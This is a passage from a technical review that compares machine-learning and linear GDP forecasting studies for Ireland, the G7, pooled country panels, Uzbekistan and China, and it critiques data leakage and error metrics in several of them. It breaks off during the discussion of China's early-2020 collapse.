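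At the Central Bank, Conefrey and Walsh extracted one factor from 62 series and used it to predict underlying domestic demand, a measure similar to MDD. Their best model was a bridge equation that also included past growth. From 2006 to mid-2018, its RMSE was 1.30 points, 30% below an AR(1)'s 1.87. A similar equation with employment growth in place of the factor had an RMSE of 1.33, so the other data added very little.

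Egan's best model, another bridge equation, let the relationship change in 2009 and 2012. It had an RMSE of 1.21 for MDD from 2006 to 2020, compared with 1.73 for a version that kept the relationship constant. A statistical test on past data picked those dates, and a forecaster could not have known them in advance. Both papers describe their charts of annual growth as in-sample, so the quarterly errors may also partly measure how well the models fit data they were estimated on. Neither paper tested trees or networks, so it is unknown whether a nonlinear method would predict domestic demand better.

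Carroll (2020), in *Forecasting Irelands Macroeconomy*, compared linear models on 20 Irish variables. A large Bayesian vector autoregression did relatively well against ARIMA models and smaller vector autoregressions, particularly for variables that measure the underlying economy.

### Can a better method help?

A better model of the domestic economy can do little to improve forecasts of Ireland's GDP. Suppose quarterly GDP growth is the sum of a domestic part with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and an independent multinational part with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Growth then has a standard deviation of 5.0 points, as in the CSO's figures since 2023. A model that predicted the domestic part perfectly and the multinational part not at all would lower the RMSE from 5.0 to 4.9. If both parts were normally distributed, it would take about 94 years of data for the expected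 Diebold-Mariano statistic for this 2% gain to reach 1.96.

If an indicator explained half of the variance that comes from multinationals, a linear model using it would have an RMSE of about 3.6, even if the model ignored the domestic economy. Monthly pharmaceutical exports might be such an indicator, though contract manufacturing and patent transfers can change GDP without any goods leaving Ireland. The success of ARIMA with explanatory variables is consistent with this, since new information about the quarter improves the forecast more than a more flexible curve does.

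Flexible methods can also learn little from one-off events. Suppose a company moves its patents to Ireland and GDP grows 20% in one quarter. If that quarter shares a tree's leaf with four quarters that average 1%, the leaf's forecast is 4.8%, and the tree will predict a small boom whenever similar conditions return. Training a network on squared errors also pushes it to fit the jump. Leaving out the quarter avoids this, but then a forest cannot forecast growth on that scale.

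The direction of some large movements is predictable. *‘Big fall’ in GDP but ‘positive signs’ in domestic economy, says CSO*, published by The Journal, quotes a CSO official as saying that the "big fall" of early 2026 was to be expected after the export surge of 2025. The size of the fall was much harder to judge. The April estimate differed from the June one by ten points, even though the CSO's flash estimates already use information from its Large Cases Unit, which collects data from the biggest companies.

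*Nowcasting to Predict* (2018), published by the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, suggests that a nowcast could also indicate the direction, and perhaps the size, of later revisions to the official figures. This is most plausible for domestic spending, which monthly indicators still track.

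## G7 countries: networks against autoregression, trees against official forecasts

GDP is much less erratic in the G7 countries than in Ireland, so forecasting models can learn more from past data. In one test, an autoregression had a lower error than an LSTM in five of the seven countries, but the autoregression's published statistics suggest that it was fitted to data that included the test quarters. On Japanese data, boosted trees and a random forest had lower errors than the IMF and the Bank of Japan, though many of the tree models' errors look too small to be genuine. An OECD test and attempts to train models on dozens of countries at once provide more reliable evidence. In the OECD test, ordinary random forests and boosted trees rarely beat an AR(1) at short horizons.

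### An LSTM and an autoregression on past growth

Kurihara and Fukushima (2019), in *AR Model or Machine Learning for Forecasting GDP and Consumer Price*, compared an LSTM with an autoregression, using only past growth as input. Their data are quarterly growth rates from 1992 to the third quarter of 2017. The LSTM uses 12 quarters to forecast the next one. Its training data cover the 48 quarters through 2003, but the first 12 can serve only as inputs, which leaves 36 training examples. The test period is the 55 quarters from 2004 on. The autoregression uses one past quarter in six countries and 11 in Japan.

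The first three columns of figures below compare the two models' RMSEs. The last two are worked out from other statistics in the paper.

| Country | AR | LSTM | LSTM relative to AR | Quarters used to fit the AR | Standard deviation of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.597 | 0.664 | 1.11 | 98 | 0.600 |
| France | 0.478 | 0.517 | 1.08 | 102 | 0.471 |
| Germany | 0.806 | 1.017 | 1.26 | 102 | 0.800 |
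| Italy | 0.703 | 0.326 | 0.46 | 102 | 0.704 |
| Japan | 0.973 | 1.135 | 1.17 | 94 | 0.980 |
| United Kingdom | 0.605 | 0.706 | 1.17 | 102 | 0.607 |
| United States | 0.754 | 0.680 | 0.90 | 104 | 0.755 |

The LSTM did better only in Italy and the United States. Kurihara and Fukushima conclude that the autoregression is "a little more appropriate" and add that the results are not very robust. They did not test any tree models.

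### An autoregression that had seen the answers

The paper does not give the number of quarters behind each autoregression, but it does give the F statistic and the adjusted $R^2$. For a regression with $k$ lags, these two determine the number of observations:

$$n=\frac{k(F-1)}{\bar{R}^2}-kF+k+1$$

For France, $F$ is 53.959 and $\bar{R}^2$ is 0.343, so $n$ is 154.4 − 53.96 + 2, or about 102. This matches the whole sample of 103 quarters, less the first, which is lost to the lag. If the model had been fitted only to the 48 training quarters, it would have had 47 observations, and the same $F$ would have implied an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.54. The results for the other countries are similar, with small differences mostly due to rounding. Kurihara and Fukushima therefore fitted the autoregressions to all the data, including the test period, while the LSTM had to forecast that period from data up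 to 2003.

The size of the autoregression's errors is also odd. The paper reports the Akaike criterion, from which one can recover the average squared residual $s^2$ and then the standard deviation of growth:

$$\ln s^2=\text{AIC}-1-\ln 2\pi-\frac{2(k+1)}{n},\qquad \text{SD}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

For France, $s$ is 0.379 and the standard deviation of growth over the full sample is 0.471. The autoregression's published RMSE is 0.478, much closer to the standard deviation than to $s$. In all seven countries, the autoregression's RMSE is within 2% of the standard deviation, which is the RMSE of a constant forecast equal to average growth.

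A likely explanation is that the software made one long forecast from the start of the sample, feeding each prediction back in as the next quarter's input. With a coefficient of 0.5, such a forecast gets very close to the average after five or six quarters and stays there. Kurihara and Fukushima say they used "full sequence prediction" for the LSTM, a term that usually describes the same procedure. If so, neither RMSE measures how well the model forecasts one quarter ahead, and the comparison is between an LSTM trained on 36 examples and an average that no forecaster could have known in 2004.

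The LSTM's success in Italy is hard to believe. Its RMSE is 0.326, about half the 0.64 of the AR(1) that fits best in hindsight. The test period includes the 2008 crisis, and a single miss of 2.5 points in 55 quarters would produce an RMSE of 0.34 even if every other forecast were perfect. The paper has at least one other apparent mistake, since its inflation results for Italy and Japan are almost identical down to the third decimal.

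Both models also forecast the last quarter of 2017, which was outside the data used to fit them. The autoregression was closer in four countries, including Italy and the United States, where the LSTM had the lower RMSE. The LSTM was closer in the other three. The average miss was 0.13 points for the autoregression and 0.20 for the LSTM. Seven forecasts for one quarter are weak evidence, but they are the paper's only fair test of both models.

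### Trees against official forecasts in Japan

In *Essays in Applied Econometrics*, a doctoral dissertation at Waseda University, Yoon (2020) compared boosted trees and a random forest with the published forecasts of the IMF and the Bank of Japan. The models forecast Japan's real GDP growth in each calendar year from 2001 to 2018, using quarterly data from late 1981 on, including consumption, prices, employment, exchange rates, bond yields and government debt. For each year, Yoon refitted them on data up to the second quarter.

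Yoon chose the settings by splitting the training data into ten blocks in time order and always validating on a block later than those used for fitting. This avoids the problem with shuffled data in the Irish random forest study.

Yoon measures accuracy mainly by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each miss as a share of actual growth:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\hat{y}_t-y_t}{y_t}\right|$$

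Over the 18 years, the MAPE was 20% for boosted trees and 67% for the random forest. The IMF's was 184% for its spring forecasts and 103% for its autumn ones, and the Bank of Japan's was 112% and 87%. Both models also had lower RMSEs than either institution, and boosted trees had the lowest.

According to *The Use of Models in Producing OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts*, official forecasts tend to cluster, and the differences between them are small compared with their average errors. The two institutions are therefore not independent benchmarks, so in a year when one misses badly, the other probably does too.

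### What forecasters know by June

The models used more information than the institutions' spring forecasts. The IMF and the Bank of Japan publish those forecasts in April, before first-quarter GDP is available, while the models used data for both the first and second quarters.

The effect of those two quarters is large because of how annual growth works. If $q_1$ to $q_4$ are this year's quarterly growth rates and $q_2'$ to $q_4'$ are last year's, growth in the calendar year is approximately

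$$\tfrac14 q_2'+\tfrac12 q_3'+\tfrac34 q_4'+q_1+\tfrac34 q_2+\tfrac12 q_3+\tfrac14 q_4$$

Growth early in the year contributes most to annual growth because it raises GDP in all the quarters that follow. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the last four account for 68% of the variance of annual growth and the last two for 11%. These assumptions are roughly true of Japan, where Kurihara and Fukushima found almost no link between one quarter's growth and the next. A forecaster in April does not know any of the last four rates, while a forecaster with data to June lacks only the last two. If neither has any skill at forecasting the missing quarters, the April forecaster's RMSE will be about 2.4 times as high.

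The autumn forecasts are a fairer benchmark. By October, the institutions had GDP for the second quarter and some monthly data for the third, so their data were at least as recent as the models'. But they had only early estimates, whereas Yoon appears to use revised data throughout. Another problem is that the Bank of Japan forecasts growth for the fiscal year, which runs from April to March. Yoon does not mention converting these forecasts to calendar years, and without a conversion even a perfect forecast would be scored as wrong.

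### Percentage errors near zero

The MAPE of 103% exaggerates how inaccurate the IMF's autumn forecasts are, because most of it comes from years when Japan hardly grew. If growth is 0.1% and the forecast is 0.6%, the error is 500%. The same half-point miss in a year with 2% growth is an error of 25%.

Yoon's table gives running averages from 2001, so each year's error can be calculated from them. The forest's average was 18.55% after ten years and 102.6% after eleven, so its error for 2011 was 11 × 102.6 − 10 × 18.55, or 943%. Growth was very close to zero that year, and the forest missed it by roughly one percentage point. In 2009, the forest predicted that GDP would fall by 2.32%, but it fell by 5.42%. That miss was about three times as large, but it counts as an error of only 57%.

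The table shows how much the MAPE depends on 2011 and on 2002, another year of almost no growth.

| Forecast | All 18 years | Without 2011 | Without 2002 and 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 20% | 19% | 8% |
| Random forest | 67% | 16% | 13% |
| IMF, autumn | 103% | 91% | 62% |
| Bank of Japan, autumn | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Boosting is ahead of the forest when all years are included, behind when 2011 is left out, and ahead again when 2002 is left out too. RMSE avoids this problem but gives great weight to 2009, when boosting missed by 1.45 percentage points and the forest by 3.1. The IMF's autumn forecast for 2009, a fall of 5.37%, was almost exactly right.

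### Errors that are too small

Both tree models have much smaller errors than the institutions in every column, so near-zero growth does not explain their lead. But the boosted trees' yearly errors are so small that they suggest a different problem. The error was 0.4% of actual growth in both 2005 and 2007, or less than 0.01 percentage points. In 11 of the 18 years, it was below 4% of growth, or less than 0.1 percentage points.

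No forecaster with data only to June should be this accurate. Japan's quarterly growth had a standard deviation of about 0.97 points from 1992 to 2017. On the assumptions above, the two missing quarters alone cause a typical error of 0.54 points in annual growth. A forecaster who knew everything else perfectly would come within 0.1 points in only two or three years out of 18. Some skill at forecasting the second half would raise this number, but it would be very unlikely to reach 11.

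One possible cause is a series called "real annual GDP" among Yoon's quarterly predictors. If it repeats the full year's figure in each quarter, the rows for the first half of the year already contain information about the second half. Yoon does not make clear whether it does. The target is also unclear, because Yoon describes it as year-on-year growth two quarters ahead. For a forecast made in the second quarter, that would be fourth-quarter growth over the same quarter a year earlier, which can differ a good deal from calendar-year growth.

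The MAPE of boosted trees averaged 40% on the validation blocks, twice as high as on the test years. Settings chosen for their low validation error should usually do somewhat worse on new data, so such a large improvement is another reason to doubt the result, although Yoon takes it as a sign that the models did not overfit. The test is weak evidence that trees can beat official forecasts until someone repeats it with data as published at the time.

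### Adaptive Trees

Woloszko (2020), in *Adaptive Trees*, an OECD working paper, adapts boosting to economies that change over time. Ordinary boosting gives a quarter from 1990 as much weight as one from last year. A rolling window discards the old data altogether, including perhaps the only housing bust on record. Adaptive Trees keep all the observations but give each one a weight that depends on its age. With $N$ observations, the weight of observation $t$ is

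$$w(t)=e^{-\gamma(1-t/N)}$$

A $\gamma$ of zero gives ordinary boosting. Woloszko chose $\gamma$ by cross-validation and usually got a value near 15. With that value and ten years of monthly data, the latest month has a weight of 1, the month before it 0.88, and a month in the middle of the sample 0.0005.

These weights fall so steeply with age that the ten years have an effective sample size of about 16 months, by the common measure $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In the earlier six-quarter example, the leaf for weak surveys contains growth rates of −1.0 and −0.4 and forecasts their average, −0.7. If the −1.0 were older and had a weight of 0.1, against 1 for the −0.4, the forecast would be −0.45.

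Woloszko also measured how much each observation affected the finished US model by removing it and recording how far the predictions moved. With $\gamma$ at 12, observations after the 2008 crisis had clearly more influence than earlier ones. With $\gamma$ at zero there was no such trend, and a few crisis months had the most influence.

### Six countries, up to two years ahead

Woloszko's pseudo-real-time test covers the G7 countries except Canada. The target is quarter-on-quarter GDP growth in the 41 quarters from the first quarter of 2007 to the first quarter of 2017. Woloszko made forecasts 3, 6, 12 and 24 months before the official release. A three-month forecast made in mid-January is for first-quarter growth, published in April, so it is an early nowcast.

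One benchmark is the OECD's Indicator Model, which averages three linear forecasts, one from business and consumer surveys, one from "hard" data such as industrial production, and one from both. All methods except the AR(1) use the same five to nine monthly indicators per country. The table gives RMSE relative to the AR(1).

| Country | Quarters of data | Adaptive Trees, 3 months | Indicator Model, 3 months | Forest, 3 months | Boosted trees, 3 months | Adaptive Trees, 12 months | Forest, 12 months | Boosted trees, 12 months |
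|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 97 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 0.97 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| United States | 125 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| France | 117 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Japan | 58 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.97 | – | – |
| Germany | 75 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| Italy | 73 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.52 |

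In forecasts three months ahead, Adaptive Trees beat the AR(1) in every country, by 37% in the United Kingdom and by 23% on average elsewhere. The ordinary forest and boosted trees mostly failed to beat the AR(1), even though it didn't use monthly indicators and they did. The linear Indicator Model was more accurate than Adaptive Trees in four of the six countries, but Adaptive Trees had a slightly better average because of the United Kingdom alone.

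Around the crisis, from 2007 to early 2010, the RMSE of Adaptive Trees was 44% lower than the Indicator Model's in the United Kingdom but 27% higher in Germany. Woloszko suggests that house prices, which are among the UK indicators, have a nonlinear effect that trees can learn. Such an effect may depend on very little data. In a single UK tree shown in the paper, the forecast for months when house prices and industrial production are both falling is −1.5%, based on ten monthly observations that could all come from one recession. According to Woloszko, Adaptive Trees adjusted to the crisis sooner but did not foresee it.

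Adaptive Trees were hardly better than the AR(1) at 12 months ahead. Woloszko's claim that they consistently beat the random forest holds at three and six months, but at 12 and 24 months the forest had the lower RMSE in four of the eight comparisons.

Adaptive Trees may have done better than ordinary boosting for reasons other than its weights. Woloszko tried 800 combinations of settings for Adaptive Trees and averaged 50 runs of the chosen one. The method also computes 70 summaries of each indicator, such as its average or volatility over periods of 3 to 36 months. For ordinary boosting, Woloszko tuned only the learning rate and always grew 500 trees, without stopping when validation errors rose. With 58 to 125 quarters of data, that could easily cause overfitting. A run of Adaptive Trees with $\gamma$ at zero would have isolated the effect of the weights, but Woloszko reports no accuracy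 figures for one.

In later OECD research, Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon predicted recessions in 20 OECD countries up to two years ahead, using real-time data. They used probit equations, which convert a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, instead of trees. Averaging many well-fitting equations matched the performance of random forests and, according to an OECD summary (2025), did better in some respects. Predicting whether a recession will occur is a different task from predicting growth, but the result suggests that a good deal of a forest's accuracy comes from averaging many models rather than from using trees.

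### Training on many countries at once

Each of these models was trained on data from one country, so Adaptive Trees had 58 quarters of data for Japan. Pooling avoids this limit by fitting a single model to data from many countries.

Whether pooling helps depends on how similar the countries are. Suppose each has $T$ quarters of data, and the true effect of a standardised predictor varies across $N$ countries with variance $\tau^2$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the estimated effect is about

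$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}}_{\text{one country}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{NT}}_{\text{pooled}}$$

Pooling adds error from the differences between countries but removes most of the error from noise. With $\sigma$ equal to 1 and 50 countries, it helps a country with 48 quarters of data if the standard deviation of the true effects across countries is below 0.14, and a country with 211 quarters if it is below 0.07. Pooling reduces the noise in every coefficient, so models with many coefficients can benefit most.

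The formula assumes that noise in different countries is unrelated, which is too optimistic because recessions often hit many countries together. The earlier formula for correlated trees in a forest also applies to countries. If the estimation errors of 50 countries have a correlation of 0.3, pooling those countries is about as useful as pooling three independent ones.

### What pooling did for US forecasts

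Fen and Undavia (2024), in *US GDP Forecasts Without US Data?*, tested this on US growth. They had 211 quarters of US data. Adding 49 other economies, with an average of about 48 quarters each, brought the total to 2,581 country-quarters. The pooled models use only GDP growth, consumption growth and unemployment. The test period runs from the last quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2020.

Their network is a GRU, a simpler version of the LSTM, with about 17,000 weights, or 80 for each quarter of US data but fewer than seven for each country-quarter in the pooled data. They also used H2O, a program that automatically tries many machine learning methods and picks one for each horizon. With pooled data, it selected XGBoost for one quarter ahead, another form of boosting for two and three, a random forest for four and a neural network for five. The linear models are an AR(2) and a VAR(4),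 a vector autoregression with four lags. The table gives RMSE in percentage points at an annual rate.

| Model | Training data | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU network | US | 3.46 | 3.37 | 3.01 | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| GRU network | Pooled | 2.35 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Automated choice | US | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.45 | 2.92 |
| Automated choice | Pooled | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
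| VAR(4) | US | 2.99 | 3.03 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| VAR(4) | Pooled | 2.37 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| AR(2) | US | 2.53 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| AR(2) | Pooled | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Pooling lowered RMSE by an average of 23% for the network, 17% for the VAR(4) and 9% for the AR(2). This order is expected, since the network has the most weights and the AR(2) has only three coefficients. When trained on US data alone, the network was worse than the AR(2) at every horizon except three quarters ahead.

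Fen and Undavia conclude that machine learning beats standard models once there are enough data, but the network's advantage is mainly over linear models trained only on US data. The pooled VAR(4), which has 13 coefficients, performs within 3% of the pooled network at every horizon. Pooling fixed the network's overfitting, but there is little sign that nonlinearity then improved its forecasts.

The case for the automated choice is stronger one quarter ahead, where XGBoost's RMSE was 17% lower than the pooled VAR(4)'s. XGBoost was also 12% more accurate than a factor model with a large set of US indicators. The professional survey was slightly better, with an RMSE of 1.86, but the XGBoost forecast contained information that the survey lacked. When Fen and Undavia regressed actual growth on both forecasts, each was statistically significant. At longer horizons, only the survey forecast was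 significant, except at five quarters, where neither was.

Beyond two quarters, the pooled models mostly learned to make cautious forecasts. The regressions in the paper imply that growth in the test period had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A constant forecast equal to the period's own average would therefore have had an RMSE of about 2.5, matching or beating nearly all the pooled forecasts three to five quarters ahead. Although a forecaster could not have known that average in advance, the comparison shows that the models had almost no ability to tell good quarters from bad ones a year ahead.

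Fen and Undavia then removed the US data from the training sample. The linear models forecast US growth about as well as before, and kept 79% of the gain from pooling on average. They suggest that recent data from France may be more useful for forecasting US growth today than US data from the 1970s. To check this, they trained a structural model (based on assumptions about how households and firms behave) on data from all countries since 1995. It did no worse than when trained with the older data as well, but worse than the version trained without US data. They call the result inconclusive.

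They also forecast growth in each country using only linear models. One quarter ahead, pooling lowered the average RMSE from 5.22 to 4.88 for the AR(2) and from 7.90 to 4.72 for the VAR(4). The VAR(4), which has more coefficients, was more accurate than the AR(2) only with pooled data.

### More countries or more indicators

Xie and colleagues pooled data for 21 economies, including Indonesia. They trained no models on single countries, so their results cannot show the effect of pooling. The results do show that some extra indicators are not worth including even when data are pooled. The table gives the RMSE of growth forecasts one quarter ahead. The data cover 1995 to 2019, and the last two years are the test period. The LSTM figures are for the network retrained on the full training sample.

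| Past quarters used | Linear regression, growth only | LSTM, growth only | Linear regression, with 20 indicators | LSTM, with 20 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 0.95 |

Adding the indicators made both the linear regression and the LSTM less accurate, and a regression on past growth alone beat the LSTM with indicators. When both models used the indicators, the LSTM was more accurate because it overfitted less. The regression had 252 inputs (21 series over 12 past quarters) and only 530 training rows.

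The effect is more extreme in a smaller sample that starts in 2013. The regression used eight quarters of all 21 series, which gave it 168 inputs and 202 training rows, and its RMSE was 5.90. The LSTM's RMSE was 0.93, and a regression on past growth alone had an RMSE of 0.65.

Xie and colleagues also tried TimesFM, a network that Google had already trained on a large collection of time series. Given all the past growth in the same dataset, it had an RMSE of 1.23, far worse than the simple regression. As with TabPFN, training on other data helps only if they resemble GDP growth, so other countries' GDP is an obvious choice of training data.

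Training on many countries is particularly useful for tree ensembles, because a forest can then forecast a recession as deep as the worst in any of them. *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Economic Growth Forecasting* (Jabrayilli, 2026) applies this idea to 85 countries from 1990 to 2022. It combines random forests, XGBoost, LightGBM and other methods by stacking, in which a further model learns how much weight to give each method's forecast. However, if the deepest recessions come from small or unstable economies, the leaves that contain them may be of little use for predicting how far GDP would fall in Germany or Japan.

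## China and Uzbekistan: growth outside the range of past data

Uzbekistan's GDP reached new highs in 2024 and 2025, and China's year-on-year growth turned negative in early 2020 for the first time in its quarterly data. In both countries, tree models had to forecast values outside the range of their training data and did badly. Changing the target variable removed most of the problem in Uzbekistan but could not have done so in China.

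### Forecasting the level of GDP

Abdurakhmonov (2026), of the Central Bank of Uzbekistan, compared nine machine learning methods with three traditional models on Uzbek data. The working paper, *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Machine Learning Methods*, was published by the Geneva Graduate Institute. The data cover the 56 quarters from 2012 to 2025 and include 67 quarterly series on prices, money, trade and other subjects. The machine learning models train on rolling windows of 44 quarters, and the test period is the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025.

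Uzbekistan freed its exchange rate in 2017, so older data may be a poor guide to the present economy. Abdurakhmonov therefore gives each quarter 8% less weight than the one after it. This leaves an effective sample of about 23 quarters, by the measure used earlier for Adaptive Trees.

The models forecast 100 times the natural logarithm of GDP, so a change of 1 is growth of about 1%. Abdurakhmonov then converted the forecasts to year-on-year growth. The table gives RMSE in percentage points. Partial least squares resembles a factor model but picks the combinations of predictors that move most closely with GDP.

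| Method | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Vector autoregression, six variables | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression, many variables | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Partial least squares | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Ridge regression | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Lasso | 0.68 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| XGBoost | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
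| Ordinary boosted trees | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 3.38 |
| Random forest | 4.43 | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.40 |
| Average of all nine machine learning methods | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.65 |

ARIMA was the most accurate single model at every horizon except two quarters ahead. The random forest's error was 6 to 11 times as large as ARIMA's.

### Where the tree errors came from

Abdurakhmonov attributes the trees' errors to growth speeding up in 2024 and 2025, but steady growth would have caused the same problem, because a tree cannot forecast GDP above the average of the training values in its highest leaf.

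The errors are about as large as this explanation implies. According to the World Bank's *Uzbekistan*, the economy grew by 6.7% in 2024 and 7.7% in 2025, an average of about 1.74 points a quarter on the log scale. The forecast is too low by one quarter's growth if the top leaf holds only the quarter before the target, and by about two quarters' growth if it holds the last three quarters, because their average is two quarters behind. The next table uses some of the leaf sizes that Abdurakhmonov's settings allowed.

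| Method | Quarters in the top leaf | Average distance from the target | Implied error | Reported RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 | 1 quarter | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 3 | 2 quarters | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Random forest | 4 | 2.5 quarters | 4.3 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The close match also points to a mistake in the test, because it requires training data that run up to the quarter just before the target, even for forecasts made a year ahead. A forecaster four quarters ahead would not have had data for the last three of those quarters. With only the data available at the time, a forest could not have forecast GDP above its level on the forecast date. Its forecast of year-on-year growth could therefore not have been above zero, and it would have missed by about seven points instead of 4.4.

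This reasoning assumes that the GDP series is seasonally adjusted, as nearly all the study's data are. The paper's inflation forecasts have a similar pattern. XGBoost's error is about 0.65 points at four of the five horizons, close to the average monthly rise in consumer prices in 2025. If the training data ran too late, all nine machine learning methods had an unfair advantage beyond one quarter ahead, and the results probably understate ARIMA's lead at those horizons.

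### Growth rates as the target

Abdurakhmonov retrained the three tree methods on two other targets, the change in log GDP over one quarter and over four quarters, keeping the same predictors and training windows. In Abdurakhmonov's charts, all three methods had much smaller errors with the right target, and their forecasts followed actual growth much more closely.

Predicting growth instead of the level of GDP works because similar growth rates recur even as GDP reaches new levels. Uzbekistan's GDP was higher in 2025 than in any earlier year, but its growth of about 7% was close to rates it had achieved before. The forecaster adds the predicted growth to the last known level, so the trees no longer have to reproduce the trend.

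Some of the weakness remained. Growth was slower and more volatile between 2017 and 2023 than before, so the best precedents for the boom were old. The declining weights gave them little influence, with a quarter from eight years earlier getting 7% of the latest quarter's weight.

Abdurakhmonov's use of the one-quarter changes also wasted information. The method calculates year-on-year growth by adding up four forecasts, each made $h$ quarters ahead. For a forecast one quarter ahead, official figures for the first three changes would already have been available, so only the fourth needed to be predicted.

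### Why ARIMA was more accurate

The ARIMA model that Abdurakhmonov's software selected takes one ordinary difference and one seasonal difference of log GDP. If $g_t$ is year-on-year growth, its forecast for the next quarter is

$$\hat{g}_{t+1}=g_t+\Theta\,e_{t-3}$$

The forecast is therefore the latest growth rate with one correction. The term $e_{t-3}$ is the model's error for the same quarter a year earlier, and $\Theta$ is usually negative. If GDP jumped unexpectedly in that quarter, growth is now measured from a higher base, so the model lowers its growth forecast.

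This suits year-on-year growth, which moves smoothly. ARIMA also has the trend built in, while the other methods had to learn it. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks its coefficients, which pulls a forecast of the level of GDP towards the average in the training data. If GDP is 15% above that average and shrinkage removes 3% of the gap, the forecast is about 0.45 points too low.

The average of the nine methods' forecasts suggests that the linear methods did make this kind of error. The RMSE of an averaged forecast can be no higher than the average of the separate RMSEs, and it reaches that limit only if all the errors move together. Three quarters ahead, the limit was 1.77 and the actual RMSE was 1.70, so the errors mostly moved together. Since the trees consistently forecast too little growth, the linear methods must usually have done so too. Abdurakhmonov tested growth-rate targets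 only for the trees, but such targets might also have helped the penalised regressions.

Abdurakhmonov's explanation is that past GDP already contains most of the useful information, so extra predictors mainly add noise. The results for the three traditional models are consistent with this, since their errors generally rise with the number of variables. But the test period also favoured ARIMA, because growth rose over two years without a sharp reversal, and a model that repeats the latest growth rate does well in such conditions. With only eight test quarters, Diebold-Mariano tests showed no significant differences between the methods.

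### China in calm years and crises

*Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts China's year-on-year growth, so its target has no such trend. It estimates growth in the current quarter from about 20 indicators, including industrial output, retail sales, steel production and growth in other economies. The forecasts cover 1996 to 2023.

They trained random forests and several kinds of boosting on the indicators themselves. They trained a second group of models, including the lasso and kernel ridge regression, on a few factors extracted from the indicators. Kernel ridge regression forecasts from the similarity between quarters.

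The training window expands, but it restarts three times to include newly available series. Forecasts from 2010 onward use only data since 2005, so the earliest of these are trained on about 20 quarters.

The table gives RMSE in percentage points. The first column starts in the third quarter of 2005. Until 2015 the experts are the institutions in the Langrun survey, run from Peking University, and in the later columns they are chief economists surveyed by the Yicai Research Institute.

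| Forecast | 2005–15 | 2008–10 | 2014–19 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 2.28 |
| XGBoost | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 1.99 |
| Average of models using indicators | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 2.16 |
| Average of models using factors | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| Kernel ridge regression on factors | 1.24 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Autoregression | 1.14 | 1.43 | – | – |
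| Average of experts | 0.65 | – | 0.17 | 0.51 |

From 2005 to 2015, the random forest and XGBoost were slightly more accurate than the best single institution in the survey, which had an RMSE of 0.60. In an earlier study of the same quarters, the best econometric model, a MIDAS regression, had an RMSE of 0.81.

The autoregression is a doubtful benchmark. Yang and colleagues calculated how much each indicator affected each model's forecasts. Industrial output, business surveys and foreign growth all had large effects in the model they call an autoregression, but a true autoregression uses none of these. The benchmark may have been an ordinary regression on all the indicators, which would easily overfit with so few quarters. A simple ARIMA model in the earlier study had an RMSE of 0.87, well below 1.14.

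The global financial crisis did little to reduce the tree models' accuracy. XGBoost was more accurate from 2008 to 2010 than in the rest of the 2005–15 period, when its RMSE was 0.65. China's growth slowed sharply but remained positive, so it stayed within or near the range of the training data. The same was true during the Asian financial crisis in 1997 and 1998, when XGBoost had an RMSE of 0.39.

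Yang and colleagues conclude that machine learning also beat the Yicai economists in the calm years from 2014 to 2019. By RMSE, the average of the factor models did beat them, but the average of the models using indicators did not. The gaps are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and China publishes growth to the nearest tenth. Growth usually changed by a tenth or two from one quarter to the next, so a forecast of no change would probably have done about as well.

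### The collapse of early 2020

China's growth fell from 5.8% at the end of 2019 to −6.9% in the first quarter of 2020. From 2020 to 2022, the average forecast of the models using indicators had an RMSE more than four times the economists'. When Yang and colleagues weighted the models by their accuracy over the previous four quarters, the RMSE fell to 1.42, still almost three times the economists' 0.51.

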